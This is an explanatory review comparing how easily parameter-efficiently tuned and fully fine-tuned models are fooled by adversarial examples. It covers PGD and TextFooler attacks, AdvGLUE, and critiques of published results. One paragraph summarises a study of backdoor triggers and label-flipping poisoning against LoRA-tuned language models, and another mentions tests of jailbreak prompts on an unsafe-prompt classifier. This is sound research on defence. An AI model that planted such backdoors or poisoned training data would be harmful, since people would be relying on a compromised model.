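# Adversarial robustness of parameter-efficiently tuned models compared with fully fine-tuned ones

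## What is being compared, and how is adversarial robustness measured?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. The altered input often looks ordinary to a person, such as a photograph with each pixel shifted by a few shades or a film review with a handful of words replaced by near-synonyms. A classifier with no defence can lose most of its accuracy on such inputs.

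Many classifiers start from a pretrained model, a large network that has already learned from general text or images, which a user then adapts to a narrower task. The user can update every weight in the network (full fine-tuning) or freeze the network and train only a small number of weights (parameter-efficient tuning). Parameter-efficient tuning takes far less memory and storage, and the resulting model is often about as accurate on ordinary test data. Published studies disagree on whether it is also as hard to fool, partly because they attacked different models in different ways and measured different things.

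### Full fine-tuning and the cheaper methods

Most of a network's weights are in matrices that multiply the numbers passing through each layer. Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them, so each new task needs its own copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one copy of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 gigabytes.

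At the other extreme, linear probing freezes the backbone, meaning the pretrained network without its task-specific output layer, and trains only a linear output layer on its features, the list of numbers the backbone computes for each input. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, write the general scheme as $\chi_v(\phi_w(x))$, where $\phi_w$ is the pretrained network and training updates only the weights $v$ of the new function $\chi$. In a linear probe, $\chi$ is linear, so it can only reweight features that the backbone already computes.

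Parameter-efficient methods fall between the two. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for them, gives a definition that covers nearly all of them. Call the pretrained weights $\Theta$ and the trained ones $\Phi$. Training on a dataset $D$ then solves

$$\Phi^* = \arg\min_{\Phi} L(D; \{\Theta, \Phi\}),$$

where $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse, and $\Phi$ is either new or a selected part of $\Theta$. The methods differ mainly in where they put $\Phi$.

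LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a pretrained matrix $W_0$ alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than either dimension. In practice, a constant factor scales the product $BA$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model is identical to the pretrained one when training begins. In the text model BERT-base, which has a width of 768, a 768 × 768 matrix holds 589,824 weights. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ each have 768 × 8 = 6,144 weights, so LoRA trains 12,288 weights, one forty-eighth as many as the full matrix holds.

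Once training ends, the user can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and discard the two factors. The deployed network then has the same architecture as a fully fine-tuned one, with no extra component for an attacker to target. However, LoRA's change to each matrix has rank 8 at most, while full fine-tuning can change the matrix in any direction. Raising $r$ loosens this limit, and Hu and colleagues note that LoRA applied to every matrix, with the biases trained as well, roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning when $r$ reaches the full rank. A result for LoRA at rank 8 may therefore not hold at rank 256.

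Adapters are small modules inserted between the frozen layers. In the design of Houlsby and colleagues, each adapter projects the layer's $d$ features down to a smaller number $m$, applies a nonlinear function, projects back up to $d$ and adds the original features to the result. Each adapter has $2md + d + m$ weights. Each layer of a Transformer, the network design behind BERT and most other current text models, gets two adapters. The projections start near zero, so the adapter at first returns its input almost unchanged. Training also updates the output layer and the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale activations.

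Karimi Mahabadi, Henderson and Ruder (2021), in *Compacter*, keep this layout but build each projection matrix from smaller pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \otimes (s_i t_i^{\top}).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of $A_i$ with that entry times the whole matrix to the right of the symbol, so two small matrices produce a large one. All the adapters share the $A_i$, and each has its own vectors $s_i$ and $t_i$. On T5-base, a text model with 222 million parameters, Compacter trains 0.047% of the weights. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to these methods, reports that a variant with one such module per layer performs as well as ordinary adapters or better, while adding 0.05% more parameters compared with 0.8% for ordinary adapters.

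Some methods add no matrices. *BitFit* (2021) trains only the task's output layer and the biases, the constants that a layer adds after its multiplication. The biases make up 0.09% of BERT-base's parameters. IA3 trains vectors that rescale some activations in each layer, element by element.

Prompt tuning places trained vectors, which need not correspond to real words, in front of the embedded input and leaves the whole model frozen. Prefix tuning puts trained vectors at those positions in every layer, so *PEFT-Ref* (2023) classes it as an enhanced variation of prompt tuning, although prefix tuning was published first. With both methods, the trained vectors accompany every input, and an attacker may or may not know them.

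For a Transformer with 12 layers of width 768, the formulas give these counts. The counts exclude the output layer, except for linear probing, which trains only that layer.

| Method | Setting | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | about 110 million |
| Adapters | $m$ = 64, two per layer, without layer normalisation | 2,379,264 |
| LoRA | rank 8, two attention matrices per layer | 294,912 |
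| Prefix tuning | 20 positions | 184,320 |
| BitFit | all biases | about 100,000 |
| IA3 | three vectors per layer | 55,296 |
| Compacter | $m$ = 64, $n$ = 4, without biases | 40,000 |
| Prompt tuning | 20 vectors | 15,360 |
| Linear probing | two classes | 1,538 |

The case for these methods is based on clean accuracy, or accuracy on unaltered inputs. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, Houlsby and colleagues measured an average of 80.0 for adapters and 80.4 for full fine-tuning of BERT-large. Hu and colleagues report 87.2 for LoRA on RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, against a published 86.4 for full fine-tuning. They also found that accuracy on two tasks with GPT-3 changed little between rank 1 and rank 64, though they do not expect a rank as small as 1 to work for every task. These scores do not measure accuracy on altered inputs. Two models can agree on nearly every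 ordinary test item but have decision boundaries at very different distances from those items.

### Attacks on images

An attacker who wants a wrong answer looks for a change to the input that raises the model's loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state this as a constrained maximisation. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the attacker seeks

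$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Here, the set $S$ of permitted changes contains every $\delta$ that moves no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, the attack budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and papers usually give the budget as a fraction of 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight levels. If the model misclassifies $x + \delta$, that input is an adversarial example.

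Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, and attacks approximate it. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 and the budget is 8, so the attack can set it anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 105, and uses a step size $\alpha$ of 2. The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ indicates whether raising the pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only this sign, so if it is positive, the pixel goes up by the full step to 107. If the sign is positive again, the next step would take the pixel to 109, so the projection $\Pi$ brings it back to 108. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values, and each step changes all of them at once.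 The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

Measured robustness depends a good deal on the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it against several attacks at a budget of 8. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. These attacks were all white-box, meaning that the attacker could read the network's weights and compute its gradients. When the attacker instead prepared the seven-step examples on a separately trained copy, the network's accuracy was 64.2%. With examples prepared on a copy that had no defence, it was 86.0%, hardly below the accuracy on unaltered images.

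Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a stronger attack can only lower it. Many image studies use AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks that counts an image as safe only if every attack in the ensemble fails on it. An adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence, including any tuned prompt, is a stricter test. It matters most when a defence disrupts the gradients that PGD follows without removing the adversarial examples.

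### Attacks on text

An attack on images can change pixels slightly, but slightly changing a word's vector usually gives a point that corresponds to no word, so attacks on text mostly swap whole words. The best-known procedure is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It is a black-box attack, meaning the attacker sees only the model's predictions and confidence scores.

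TextFooler first ranks the words by deleting each one in turn and recording how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops. If a deletion flips the prediction, the rise in confidence for the new label is added to the word's score. Suppose a classifier gives the review "the plot is tedious and the jokes fall flat" a 95% chance of being negative, but 60% without "tedious". That word scores 0.35 and probably ranks first. TextFooler discards function words such as "the", since changing them would break the grammar.

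TextFooler then works down the list. For each word, it gathers up to 50 synonyms whose word vectors are closest to that word's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It substitutes each candidate into the sentence and uses a separate encoder network to discard any that change the sentence's meaning too much. The model classifies the remaining sentences. If any of them change the prediction, TextFooler returns the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words before the prediction changes.

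On short film reviews, this attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and querying the model 166 times on average. On the much longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. There the attack changed only 6.1% of the words but needed 1,134 queries.

TextFooler uses only the model's outputs, so it runs the same way on a fully fine-tuned model and on one with a LoRA update or a prefix, which makes it convenient for comparing tuning methods. Its search is greedy and never revisits a word it has replaced, so a model that withstands it may still have adversarial examples nearby. The budget is also looser than for images. It consists of several thresholds, and Jin and colleagues point out that relaxing the synonym thresholds yields more candidates but reduces similarity to the original. "TextFooler accuracy" is therefore not directly comparable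 between studies that use different thresholds.

### Training against attacks

The most common defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for the weights that do best against the worst permitted change:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left( \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right).$$

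The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, the program runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. It then attacks the next batch using the new weights. With seven PGD steps, as on CIFAR-10, each update needs seven extra gradient computations.

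Adversarial training can greatly improve robustness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a normally trained network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM, while an adversarially trained one kept 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack in the study, at the same budget. However, adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%.

Parameter-efficient adversarial training keeps the inner maximum and restricts the outer minimum to $\Phi$. The frozen part may be a standard backbone or one that was itself adversarially trained. Mądry and colleagues give a reason to doubt that training a few weights is enough. When trained against PGD, their smallest networks ended up predicting one class for every input, although the same networks learned the task well from unaltered images. But those networks were small throughout, so the experiments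 do not settle whether a large frozen backbone with few trained weights would also fail.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Studies report the outcome of an attack in two main ways, and the two can disagree about which model is better. Robust accuracy counts correct answers under attack as a share of all test inputs. Attack success rate starts from the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, and gives the share of those that the attack turned into errors:

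$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

Different measures of robustness can rank the same two models differently. Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 90% to 45% and another's from 80% to 44%. The first model has the higher robust accuracy, 45% against 44%. However, the attack success rate, which is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack overturns, is 50% for the first model and 45% (36/80) for the second, so the second is more robust by that measure. The second model also has the smaller raw drop in accuracy, which some papers report, at 36 points against 45.

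A low attack success rate can make a weak model look robust. A classifier that gives every input the same label never changes its answer, so every attack on it has a success rate of zero, but on a balanced two-class task it is right only half the time, with or without an attacker. Tuning methods differ in clean accuracy, sometimes by several points, so a reader who sees only success rates can't tell whether the method that seems more robust just had fewer correct answers to begin with. If clean accuracy is also reported, the reader can convert between success rate and accuracy under attack.

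### Attacks during training

All of these attacks happen at test time, when the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. Other attacks corrupt the training data. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker spoils some examples, for instance by flipping their labels, so that the model performs worse overall. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, in a few examples and gives them all the same label. The model then behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input. A model can resist test-time attacks without resisting attacks on its training data, and vice versa.

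In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (ICML 2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues compared rank-8 LoRA with full fine-tuning on BERT-large and found that which method is more robust depends on the attack. LoRA lost more accuracy when training labels were flipped, and the gap widened as the share of flipped labels grew. But it held up better, by up to 30% on some tasks, against a backdoor planted in fewer than 0.5% of training examples. Raising the rank made LoRA more resistant to flipped labels and less resistant to backdoors, even though accuracy after clean training stayed level. The researchers explain that a low-rank update restricts training to a simpler space, which leaves less room for a hidden trigger but also less capacity to absorb noise. LoRA's advantage against backdoors was smaller on a generative model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, where three backdoor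 attacks succeeded 87% to 93% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% after LoRA. The LoRA runs on BERT-large also used a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, so some of the difference there may come from the learning rate rather than the rank.

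## Are text classifiers tuned with few parameters easier to fool?

Published comparisons give opposite answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Within or Beyond?*, conclude that full fine-tuning produces the more robust model, and they recommend it to anyone with the resources. Han, Pang and Wu (2021), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, conclude that adapters give more robustness than full fine-tuning. Neither group used adversarial training. Liu and colleagues tested every model on the same ready-made adversarial examples, while Han and colleagues attacked each model separately.

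### Ready-made adversarial examples

AdvGLUE is a fixed set of adversarial examples for tasks from GLUE. The tasks are to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and two versions of MNLI) and whether a passage contains the answer to a question (QNLI). Liu and colleagues tuned RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large on the ordinary GLUE data, chose the best model using ordinary validation data and tested it on AdvGLUE. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each update during training.

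| Method | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | MNLI-MM | QNLI | RTE | Average, base | Average, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 34.62 | 39.48 | 31.48 | 30.04 | 42.12 | 41.75 | 36.58 | 55.44 |
| Prefix tuning | 43.91 | 42.30 | 23.14 | 24.69 | 47.97 | 25.92 | 34.66 | 55.31 |
| IA3 | 26.35 | 43.58 | 31.40 | 27.20 | 36.48 | 25.92 | 31.82 | 50.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 39.18 | 39.74 | 27.27 | 19.75 | 37.16 | 22.22 | 30.89 | 53.96 |
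| AdaLoRA | 39.18 | 34.61 | 19.83 | 17.90 | 41.89 | 27.16 | 30.10 | 54.63 |
| BitFit | 19.59 | 29.48 | 30.57 | 22.83 | 37.16 | 29.62 | 28.21 | 52.02 |

*The six task columns are for RoBERTa-base.*

Full fine-tuning has the best average at both sizes, but the ranking varies by task. On RoBERTa-base, prefix tuning beats full fine-tuning on SST-2, QQP and QNLI. On RoBERTa-large, full fine-tuning has the lowest QNLI score of the six methods, 52.64%, compared with 62.16% for AdaLoRA and IA3.

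RTE accounts for more than half of full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA on the smaller model. Without that task the lead shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.9, and prefix tuning moves ahead of full fine-tuning, with 36.4% against 35.5%. (The earlier preprint, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, prints several RTE scores for RoBERTa-large ten points lower, but only the later figures agree with the averages in both versions.)

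Liu and colleagues do not give AdvGLUE's test-set sizes, but the scores make it possible to work them out. Of the 60 scores for parameter-efficient methods across the two models, 56 correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 148, 78, 121, 162, 148 and 81 items, in the order of the table's columns. That makes 738 items in all. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items is

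$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which comes to about 4 points for LoRA's SST-2 score. LoRA's lead of 4.6 points over full fine-tuning on that task is smaller than the standard error of the difference, 5.6 points, so the reversals on single tasks are weak evidence too.

The six-task averages are more precise. On RoBERTa-base, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Full fine-tuning leads LoRA by a little more than two standard errors and BitFit by more than three, but its lead over prefix tuning is well within sampling error. On RoBERTa-large, where the standard error is about 2.7 points, no method trails full fine-tuning by as much as two standard errors. These estimates treat the mistakes of the two models being compared as independent. Both models were tested on the same items, so the true sampling error is probably smaller, but the estimates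 also leave out variation between training runs.

It is hard to add that variation back in. Most of the parameter-efficient scores fit a whole number of correct answers, which an average over several runs usually would not. They therefore look like single runs, even though the published table prints a standard deviation beside each one. Only 2 of the 12 scores for full fine-tuning fit a whole number, so the full fine-tuning scores may be averages. If so, the two sets of scores were not computed in the same way.

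The way AdvGLUE's examples were chosen may also skew the comparison. Every RoBERTa-base model in the table scores below 50% on the four two-class tasks, where random guessing would score 50%. Scores that low suggest that AdvGLUE's makers selected items because some earlier model got them wrong. Liu and colleagues do not say which models those were, but adversarial examples work best on the model they were made for, as Mądry and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. If AdvGLUE's makers used fully fine-tuned relatives of BERT, the test was harder for fully fine-tuned models, and the real advantage of full fine-tuning could be larger than the table shows. A fixed set of examples also cannot show how easily an attacker could fool a particular LoRA model by targeting it directly.

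### Misleading passages

Liu and colleagues have firmer evidence from Adversarial SQuAD, which tests question answering rather than classification. The model has to find an answer in a passage to which someone has added misleading text. Each of the test's five parts has between 1,000 and 10,000 questions, so sampling error is much smaller, roughly 0.7 points for a difference between two averages. The scores below are the percentages of answers that exactly match the correct one.

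| Method | Base, original | Base, adversarial | Large, original | Large, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 82.31 | 70.06 | 85.71 | 74.87 |
| AdaLoRA | 81.24 | 68.33 | 84.91 | 74.78 |
| IA3 | 79.27 | 66.87 | 85.26 | 74.63 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 77.78 | 66.73 | 82.34 | 71.11 |
| BitFit | 79.74 | 66.11 | 80.60 | 66.33 |
| Prefix tuning | 78.97 | 64.93 | 82.86 | 72.81 |

The RoBERTa-base results do not show that LoRA is easier to mislead than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning leads by 4.5 points on the original passages and by 3.3 points on the altered ones. With the misleading text, full fine-tuning loses 14.9% of its original accuracy and LoRA loses 14.2%, so LoRA scores lower under attack because it was less accurate to begin with. A user who wants the most correct answers would still choose full fine-tuning.

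On RoBERTa-large, AdaLoRA and IA3 come within a quarter of a point of full fine-tuning, and each beats it on three of the five parts. Liu and colleagues also tuned OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. It scored 62.38% on the altered passages after full fine-tuning, 62.07% after IA3 and 61.52% after LoRA. The standard deviations of the scores on the separate parts are mostly between one and two points, so these results are close to a tie.

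Robustness did not rise steadily with the number of trained weights when Liu and colleagues varied how many of RoBERTa-base's top layers they trained. Average accuracy on AdvGLUE was 36.4% with one layer trained, 31.8% with three, 32.3% with six and 36.6% with all twelve. On ordinary data, the model with one trained layer was 12 points less accurate than the model with all twelve trained. On RoBERTa-large, training every layer was clearly best, but training six layers did worse than training one. LoRA shows no trend with rank either. RoBERTa-base scored 66.7%, 68.2% and 67.2% on Adversarial SQuAD at ranks 8, 16 and 32.

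### Attacking each model separately

Han and colleagues trained BERT-base on SST-2 with either adapters or full fine-tuning. They attacked the models with PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms from WordNet and, like TextFooler, searches for replacements that fool the particular model under attack. Before ordinary training, they also trained each model for a varying number of epochs to fill in missing words in the task's own text. The attack succeeded less often against the model with adapters.

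The result appears only as a curve, with no numbers in the text, and covers one attack, one dataset and one model. The curve shows attack success rate, which can make a model with low clean accuracy look more robust than it is. This probably matters little here because the clean accuracies were close: 92.32% for full fine-tuning, 91.97% for adapters and 92.78% for adapters with the extra pretraining. A bigger concern is that Han and colleagues report no repeated runs for the attack, although they trained with ten random seeds to study the stability of clean accuracy on RTE.

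The two studies are compatible. A model with adapters could be harder to attack with PWWS on SST-2, while a model with LoRA does worse on a fixed set of examples that covers six tasks. Even on AdvGLUE, full fine-tuning does worse than LoRA and prefix tuning on SST-2, though better than IA3 and BitFit.

### Do the theoretical explanations work?

Both groups draw on the fact that parameter-efficient tuning changes the pretrained model less than full fine-tuning does, but they reach opposite conclusions. Han and colleagues suggest that updating the whole model lets it overfit the task, so that a small change in the input can alter the prediction, whereas an adapter only adds a correction to the original features. They offer this as a likely explanation but don't test it separately. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with fewer trained weights has less capacity to resist disturbance, and present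 five theorems.

Theorem 1 states that the models reachable by parameter-efficient tuning are a strict subset of those reachable by full fine-tuning. This is true of LoRA and BitFit, which only change existing weights, but less clear for adapters and prefixes, which add components to the network. Where the theorem holds, it implies only that the most robust model reachable by full fine-tuning is at least as robust as the most robust LoRA model. Ordinary training lowers the loss on unaltered examples rather than maximizing robustness, and the larger set also contains more fragile models that fit those examples well.

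Theorem 2 limits how far tuning can move the model's output away from the pretrained model's output. The limit depends on the size of the weight changes rather than their number, and even a rank-1 update can be very large. The theorem also doesn't establish whether staying close to the pretrained model helps or hurts robustness. Theorem 3 predicts that raising the rank stops helping beyond some point, which is consistent with the flat LoRA results. Theorem 5 concerns how much a model gains from more training data when there is no attacker.

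Theorem 4 is the one about robustness. It compares the change in loss that a disturbance $\epsilon$ causes under each kind of tuning:

$$\Delta L_{\text{full}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^{\top} H^{-1} \epsilon, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{PEFT}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon_{\parallel}^{\top} H_{\Phi}^{+}\, \epsilon_{\parallel} + \epsilon_{\perp}^{\top} \nabla L.$$

Here, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient. The disturbance is split into $\epsilon_{\parallel}$, which lies in the directions the tuning method can move the weights, and $\epsilon_{\perp}$, which lies outside them. $H_{\Phi}^{+}$ is the inverse of $H$ restricted to the tunable directions, or its nearest equivalent where no inverse exists. According to the theorem, $\Delta L_{\text{PEFT}}$ is always the larger of the two.

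In the proof, Liu and colleagues add $\epsilon$ to the training gradient and work out how the weights would change in response. The theorem therefore concerns disturbed training, which is closer to data poisoning than to adversarial examples. The proof doesn't cover attacks such as TextFooler, which change the words in the input to a finished model and leave its weights alone.

The claim also fails as stated. Suppose the disturbance lies entirely outside the tunable directions. The difference between the two changes in loss is then

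$$\epsilon_{\perp}^{\top} \nabla L - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon_{\perp}^{\top} H^{-1} \epsilon_{\perp}.$$

Reversing the direction of the disturbance flips the sign of the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Adding the differences for the two directions therefore cancels the first terms and leaves $-\epsilon_{\perp}^{\top} H^{-1} \epsilon_{\perp}$. This sum is negative because the proof assumes that $H$ is positive definite, so the difference cannot be positive in both directions. The proof obtains a positive difference by using the disturbance that makes the difference largest, which does not show that the difference is positive for other disturbances.

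Disturbances inside the tunable directions cause trouble as well. Take a model with two weights, of which only the first is trained, and let

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \epsilon = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left entry of $H^{-1}$ is 2/3, so the formula for full fine-tuning gives a change of 1/3. Restricted to the first weight, $H$ is 2, with inverse 1/2, so the formula for parameter-efficient tuning gives a change of 1/4. The parameter-efficient model is therefore less sensitive in this example. The proof relies on an inequality that implies the opposite, but for a positive definite $H$ that inequality generally holds in the other direction. The theorem therefore does not establish that parameter-efficient models suffer more from bad training data, though they may for some kinds, as Liang and colleagues found for LoRA with flipped labels.

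Liu and colleagues also observe that the weight changes from parameter-efficient tuning cluster tightly around zero, and they link this sharp peak to research on sharp and flat minima. In that research, sharpness means how quickly the loss rises when the weights move, which a histogram of weight changes does not measure.

### The output layer also matters

Robustness depends on more than the number of trained weights. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) updated every weight of RoBERTa-base in two ways. The usual way adds a new, randomly initialised output layer to the model. Their alternative adds a phrase with a blank to the input, such as "This movie is ___", and the model fills the blank using its pretrained output layer. If the model assigns a higher probability to "great" than to "terrible", the review counts as positive.

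They ran four attacks on 1,000 test items from each of several datasets and averaged the results over three seeds. The table gives accuracy on unaltered text and under the TextFooler attack.

| Dataset | New output layer, clean | Blank filling, clean | New output layer, attacked | Blank filling, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.6 | 93.9 | 40.2 | 46.9 |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.5 | 94.3 | 42.9 | 51.5 |
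| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 80.6 | 82.0 | 28.2 | 42.9 |

Clean accuracy barely changed, but accuracy under attack rose by 7 to 15 points. The average gain across all four attacks on these datasets was 8 points, larger than full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA on AdvGLUE. On BoolQ under TextFooler, blank filling also beat a model with a new output layer and adversarial training, which scored 39.0%.

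To find out why, Raman and colleagues added randomly initialised weights to the blank-filling model, and its robustness dropped sharply. When they removed a random 768 × 768 matrix from the usual output layer, robustness improved. The choice of words for the blank hardly mattered, since "jack" and "jill" worked about as well as words related to the labels. Without pretraining, the two approaches were about equally robust, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the task close to the one the model learned in pretraining. Some of the benefit may simply come from averaging over several phrases. Raman and colleagues usually did this, and they found that using more phrases made the model harder to fool.

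This complicates any comparison of tuning methods, because a parameter-efficient classifier often also has a new output layer, which can have more trained weights than the rest of the model. In *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning for low-resource text classification*, Nwaiwu (2025) trained 739,586 weights when applying LoRA to DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. LoRA, at rank 8 on two matrices in each of six layers, accounts for 147,456 of them. The other 80% are in the new output layers. If random output weights are a main source of weakness, LoRA and full fine-tuning both have it, and a study that gives one method a different output layer would also measure the effect of that difference. Raman and colleagues did not test LoRA or adapters, so it is unclear whether blank filling would help them as much.

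### Do word-swap attacks preserve meaning?

An attack fools a classifier only if the correct answer stays the same. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) doubt that most successful word swaps preserve meaning, as is usually required. They attacked a fully fine-tuned BERT-base with TextFooler, PWWS and two methods that use BERT to propose replacements. They then asked crowd workers to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, that individual substitutions preserved the meaning. When workers could see the surrounding words, only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 13% of PWWS's scored above 5, the value for "somewhat agree".

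Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every substitution is acceptable. If each substitution independently has a 24% chance of being acceptable, an attack that changes two words has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

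No one rated the complete altered texts, so the figure depends on the assumption of independence. Hauser and colleagues argue that this assumption favors the attacks, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several odd words in it. A larger problem is that a text's meaning can change while its correct label stays the same. If "pizza" is replaced with "burger" in an angry restaurant review, the review is still negative, and a classifier that labels it positive is wrong. In the user study by Raman and colleagues, people's accuracy was 11% lower on adversarial examples than on the originals. Some of the labels had probably changed or become unclear, but far fewer than 96%.

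The rules for acceptable swaps also strongly affect the results. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so small changes can add up to a large departure from the original. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare every version with the original, its success rate on AG News fell from 85% to 25%. Stricter similarity thresholds brought it down to 7.5%. Tuning methods might therefore rank differently under strict rules than under loose ones. This concern applies most to the adapter result of Han and colleagues, because PWWS has no similarity check beyond its list of synonyms.

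### What a fair comparison needs

A difference in accuracy between tuning methods can come from the learning rate instead of the methods themselves. Nwaiwu used the same rate, 0.0005, for every method and trained on 1,000 examples. On Amazon reviews, LoRA reached 90.9% accuracy and full fine-tuning 50.0%. Nwaiwu attributes the failure to overfitting and calls parameter-efficient tuning necessary for "robust generalization". The study includes no attacks, so this refers to accuracy on ordinary test data. But the fully fine-tuned model's scores are identical to those of a classifier that gives every review the same label. The learning rate was also 25 times a conventional one for full fine-tuning, so the model may have failed to learn rather than overfitted.

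Tuning the learning rate can remove full fine-tuning's apparent advantage over LoRA. In an October 2026 preprint, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter encoder to recognise unsafe prompts. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning scored 84.63% balanced accuracy and LoRA 82.57%, a difference of 2.06 points over 15 seeds each. They then tried six learning rates per method, with five seeds per rate, and chose the best on validation data used only for that purpose. When they repeated the comparison at the chosen rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference fell well within the 2-point margin they had set in advance as too small to matter. LoRA's results also varied much less between seeds.

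LoRA's best learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues list learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00003 and no separate range for LoRA. If they used that range for both methods, it may have lowered LoRA's scores. That would be consistent with its low scores on the original SQuAD questions, although its average on ordinary GLUE data was higher than that of full fine-tuning.

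Models that are equally accurate on ordinary data may not be equally robust, and the new study does not settle whether they are. Alderete and colleagues also tested their models on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes disguised harmful requests. The fully fine-tuned encoder scored 69.6% and the LoRA encoder 63.8%, a wider gap than on ordinary prompts. But these scores come from models trained at conventional learning rates, before the learning-rate search that removed LoRA's deficit on ordinary data. The prompts are also fixed, as in AdvGLUE, so the scores do not measure how well each model withstands an attack aimed at it.

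A fair test of robustness would combine this kind of tuning with a fresh attack on every trained model, the same output layer for both methods and a strict check on meaning. It would also need more test items than AdvGLUE has. At an accuracy of about 35%, reducing the standard error of the difference between two models to one percentage point takes roughly 4,500 items per model if the models' mistakes are independent. Liu and colleagues appear to have used about a sixth as many.

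## Are image classifiers tuned with few parameters easier to fool?

Image attacks avoid a problem that complicates the text results, because moving every pixel value by one level out of 255 does not change a photograph's correct label. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven tuning methods under an attack of this size. Most of the parameter-efficient methods balanced accuracy and robustness better than full fine-tuning on most datasets, but linear probing did worse on all of them. The length of training also had a large effect. There is little reason to expect the differences between methods to persist under larger pixel changes.

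### Robustness rises and then falls during training

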